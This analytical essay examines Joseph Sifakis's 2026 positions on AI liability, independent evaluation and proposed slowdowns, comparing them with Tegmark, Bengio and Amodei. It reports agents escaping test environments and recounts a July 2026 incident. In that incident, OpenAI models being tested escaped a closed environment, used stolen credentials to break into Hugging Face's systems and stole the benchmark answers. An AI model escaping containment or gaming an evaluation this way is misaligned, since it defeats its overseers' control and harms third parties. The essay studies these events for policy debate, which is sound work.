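Nobody can look up what goal a large language model is pursuing. Russell once asked the AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck whether GPT-4 had developed internal goals of its own. "We have no idea," Bubeck answered, according to Struckman and Kupiec. Bengio would worry about the goals the model might have, while Sifakis would worry that a company was selling it when nobody could answer Russell's question.

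The escapes from test environments that Sifakis acknowledges are harder for him to explain. If nobody told the agents to leave, Bengio's account fits better, because the behaviour came from the system and not from a customer who misused it. But an agent may leave because its task is easier to finish outside, not because it is trying to survive.

Sifakis could rightly call an agent's escape from its test environment a defect in a product that its makers do not understand. But his methods do not handle this defect well. If a car brakes badly in rain, testers can add rain to their list of test conditions. An agent that escapes ends up in situations that nobody listed, so the testers can no longer say what they have covered.

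A model can also escape while a laboratory is still testing it, so a licence for selling it to hospitals or car makers would not prevent the escape. Sifakis could extend his rule against using unverified systems to cover use inside the laboratory, but the rule would then regulate AI development itself, which would bring him much closer to Tegmark.

### What would show that a system is safe?

Tegmark wants an agency for AI like the FDA, which approves medicines in the United States. A company would have to wait until it had convinced experts that its system is safe and that the benefits outweigh the risks, however long that took. Bengio wants to change what companies build. He described to Pomeroy and Whiting (2026) a kind of AI with no hidden agenda. It would start from a model that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own.

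The strictest standard in the alarmed camp is the one most like Sifakis's. As Aaronson described that camp, its members would resume scaling only when people understand AI so deeply that they can explain mathematically why it won't do anything bad. Sifakis likewise wants the kind of theory that explains why a bridge stands. Both want an explanation as well as a good record, but they differ over what the explanation should cover. Sifakis has in mind requirements such as "never hit anything", which apply to a given machine in given surroundings, while the alarmed camp wants assurance about whatever a very capable system might decide to do.

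When an explanation is missing, Sifakis can fall back on test coverage and failure rates. That works for cars because crashes are frequent enough to count and society survives them. Showing that a disaster happens less than once in a million runs requires about three million disaster-free runs, and nobody can collect that evidence safely if the first disaster is permanent. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that software developers normally release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with AI there may be a future in which "you only have one shot".

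Liability has the same limit. Albergotti asked Tegmark whether a lawsuit would come too late. Tegmark agreed that it would for human extinction, but he expected many smaller disasters first. He thought making companies pay for those would make them more cautious and slow them down.

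## Why Sifakis rejected a slowdown in 2026

Liability is close to the centre of Sifakis's position, whereas Tegmark treats it as one of several restraints on AI. In October 2026 Sifakis presented it as the alternative to slowing AI down. He told 吴, who interviewed him for the Shanghai news site The Paper on 21 October, that he did not favour slowing technical progress to solve the safety problem. He thought the problem to solve was who answers for the harm. 吴 paraphrased him in Chinese, probably from remarks in another language, so the exact wording is not strong evidence of what he said. His position is still clear enough, because he had argued much the same in a speech the day before.

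### What he wants instead

Sifakis thinks nobody should use a system that is not safe. If a system does cause harm, in his view, its developer and manufacturer must answer for it, even if it was too clever or its behaviour was hard to predict. He gave the example of a cyberattack, for which the law can punish a human attacker. Somebody must still be responsible when an AI agent is involved, and he would not excuse the developer just because the agent was acting on its own.

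Sifakis also finds it unacceptable for developers to decide whether their own products are safe. He wants independent regulators to do this, and he objects to assessment bodies set up by AI companies. He told 吴 that ordinary passengers can hardly tell from daily experience whether a robotaxi is safe. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a robotaxi had a fatal crash every 10 million miles, about ten times the human rate, someone who rode five miles in it every day for a year would have roughly a 1 in 5,500 chance of being in such a crash, so nearly all its passengers would think it was safe.

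In his speech of 20 October, Sifakis accepted much of the evidence that worries other people. According to 蒋, who covered it for Jiemian News, he said that agents already outdo humans at some tasks and show signs of improving themselves. But he rejected the popular story that agents will evolve by themselves into a superintelligence that may seek survival and domination. He said this story gives companies an excuse to deploy unsafe systems and lets developers shed some of their responsibility. He said the real danger lay in the debate about self-evolution and superintelligence.

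He also called for global regulation and criticised the United States for preferring self-regulation and the market, while crediting China and the European Union with trying to prevent harm. A recent example of US self-regulation was the voluntary safety standard that President Trump and technology executives had signed at the White House on 29 September, as The Paper reported.

But this picture of the three powers is too simple. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a Trump administration that had spent two months restricting the most advanced models, though with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two of its Claude models for several weeks. The European Union, meanwhile, has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which dealt with the issue Sifakis considers most important. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced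 AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), a podcast with a member of the European Parliament and the Future of Life Institute's head of European policy, discusses the gaps this left.

His praise for China needs some caution too. Newsgd's *2007 Turing laureate* (2026) reports that a large Chinese mobility platform, which it does not name, appointed him chief scientific adviser to its AI innovation centre in June 2026. He therefore works with an industry that he wants others to judge independently. That does not make him wrong, and he criticised the industry's test data at a robotaxi company's own event.

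### The proposals on the table

Calls for a slowdown grew louder after a break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The company had been testing two models on a cybersecurity benchmark in a closed environment. The models found an unknown vulnerability, reached the open internet, and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They stole the answers to the benchmark from those systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names a second victim, Modal Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training.

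A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also points out that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted a slowdown to be possible, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. Sifakis's objection hardly applies to this letter, since someone who thinks a slowdown is a bad solution today could still want the means to carry one out.

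The requests in September went further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that voluntary slowdowns should become "commonplace" until the industry has safety standards (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*, 2026). Amodei called for a slower pace a few days later. He said his company was seeking "a middle way" between building AI recklessly fast and not building it, which would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers (AFP, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Senator Chris Murphy replied that the industry could not protect Americans (IBTimes UK, *Chris Murphy Says AI Industry 'Can't' Protect Americans*, 2026). Sifakis has a similar view of companies that judge themselves.

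Sifakis cannot have been rejecting Amodei's detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, because it did not appear until November. Amodei opposes a general pause. He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a laboratory uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a laboratory produced such a model every 180 days, the wait would lengthen the cycle to 240 to 270 days, unless its staff could do the same work without the model. Sifakis has himself asked for something like the outside testing. He would probably dislike the wait, because it delays a laboratory whether or not anyone has found a fault in the model.

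### Are the companies avoiding responsibility?

Sifakis thinks some companies have mixed motives for warning about their own products. He told 吴 that cyber risks deserve attention, but that companies that show off agents able to find security holes and organise attacks may also be pressuring governments and the public and advertising the power of their technology. He called this a kind of coercion.

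Others share his suspicion. Houser argued in *The Other AIs* (2026) that talk of AI's unprecedented power inspires awe that attracts funding, and that a slowdown might also benefit certain companies. Timnit Gebru, who had criticised the pause letter in 2023, told The Paper that companies should not get to use "loss of control" as an excuse.

The suspicion is reasonable, but it explains only part of what happened in 2026. The July break-in was not staged. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained it days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, and had already contacted law enforcement. Amodei's plan would let a government block his own company's training runs, which is an odd request if he is trying to escape responsibility. The plan might still help Anthropic, because large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor, but a warning that helps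 a business can still be true.

A belief in loss of control does not have to weaken liability either. Under English law, someone who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, however careful they were, because tigers are known to be dangerous. If AI is like Bengio's tiger cub, a company that told a court its model was too clever to predict would be supporting the victim's case. Sifakis is right that unpredictability is a bad excuse, but people who fear superintelligence can agree with him.

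### How independent are the outside evaluators?

Six days before Sifakis spoke to 吴, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI described a similar scheme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

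METR is a separate nonprofit, so this arrangement is better than the company-made assessment bodies Sifakis objected to, but it probably still falls short of what he wants. The laboratory decides which evaluators to let in and can remove passages from their reports. Some redactions are sensible, since a report that explains how a model breaks into networks could help criminals. But readers cannot tell whether a redacted passage protected a trade secret or concealed a bad result.

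An evaluator could get around this by showing the full text to a public authority. Bank examiners do roughly this when they keep most of their findings confidential but report to a regulator that can give the bank orders. METR cannot order a laboratory to withhold a model, even if it publishes a damning report.

### Did he change his mind?

In May 2025 Sifakis had spoken sympathetically of the six-month pause as a way to gain time. Stopping the most advanced training runs for six months slows technical progress, and the people who wanted a slowdown in 2026 gave the same reason for it. Altman said the pace might have to slow "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios. Unless Sifakis had changed his mind, it is hard to see why gaining time was a good enough reason in 2025 but not in 2026.

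He may instead have seen the pause only as a way to gain time for regulation. In 2025 he described the petition as a response to slow regulation, and in 2026 he rejected slowing progress as a solution to the safety problem. These views are compatible, because a pause can give regulators time without itself solving the safety problem. His aim also stayed the same. In July 2026 he was still complaining that there was no consensus on what to regulate and asking for ways to enforce the rules, according to Newsgd.

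His words fit this second reading better, but the evidence for it is mostly a qualification in a paraphrase, and 吴 does not report asking him about the 2023 letter. If he still valued a pause as a way to gain time, the 2026 calls for a slowdown were an obvious occasion to say so, but there is no report that he did, and this reading does not explain why.

The best explanation may be that different people were asking for a slowdown. Company executives had also signed the 2023 letter, but by September 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories were calling for a slowdown themselves, and Sifakis suspected companies of talking about danger to avoid responsibility. He had also told Newsgd that the chances of a global agreement on AI were slim. A slowdown gains little time if rival countries ignore it, whereas a country can enforce liability against anyone who does business there. Sifakis did not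 connect these points himself.

Between the two interviews, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* names Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the signatories. It is unknown whether Sifakis signed. More than 50,000 people did, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and press reports name only a few of them. The demand resembles his rule that nobody should use a system until someone has verified it. But it treats superintelligence as a real prospect, and a year later he was calling the whole debate about superintelligence a danger.

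### Harm that nobody can pay for

Tegmark agreed that a lawsuit would come too late for human extinction. Defenders of a slowdown can add that some smaller disasters would still cost more than any company could pay. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *H* the damage it does, and *A* everything the company owns. If the company is fully liable, then:

society's expected loss = p × H

company's expected bill = p × min(H, A)

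If a company worth 1 trillion dollars has a 1% chance of causing 10 trillion dollars of damage, society's expected loss is 100 billion dollars, but the company's expected bill is only 10 billion. A company that cared only about money would spend no more than 10 billion to remove the risk. Compulsory insurance would help, up to the amount insurers could pay. If the damage were human extinction, the company's expected bill would be zero, because nobody would be left to sue.

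Liability also has more ordinary problems. In October 2026 support was growing for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. But Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, warned that it might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The worry about open source makes sense because a developer who gives a model away earns little from it and cannot control how others use it.

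Liability looks much better for something like the July break-in, where the victims are known, the damage is limited, and OpenAI could pay for it. Most of the harms Sifakis talks about are of this kind.

The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws argued in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated efforts to pace AI development are "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe. That seems too strong, because an independent regulator with the power to stop a dangerous training run might prevent the same catastrophe without slowing everyone else.

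Sifakis could endorse such a regulator, and he has never relied on liability alone. Keeping unsafe systems out of use prevents harm. But the July break-in happened during a test, so to prevent something like it, the regulator would need much the same power over laboratories that Amodei proposed in November. Progress would then slow whenever the regulator refused permission, and the delay could last far longer than six months if the regulator demanded the evidence Sifakis wants for safety-critical work.
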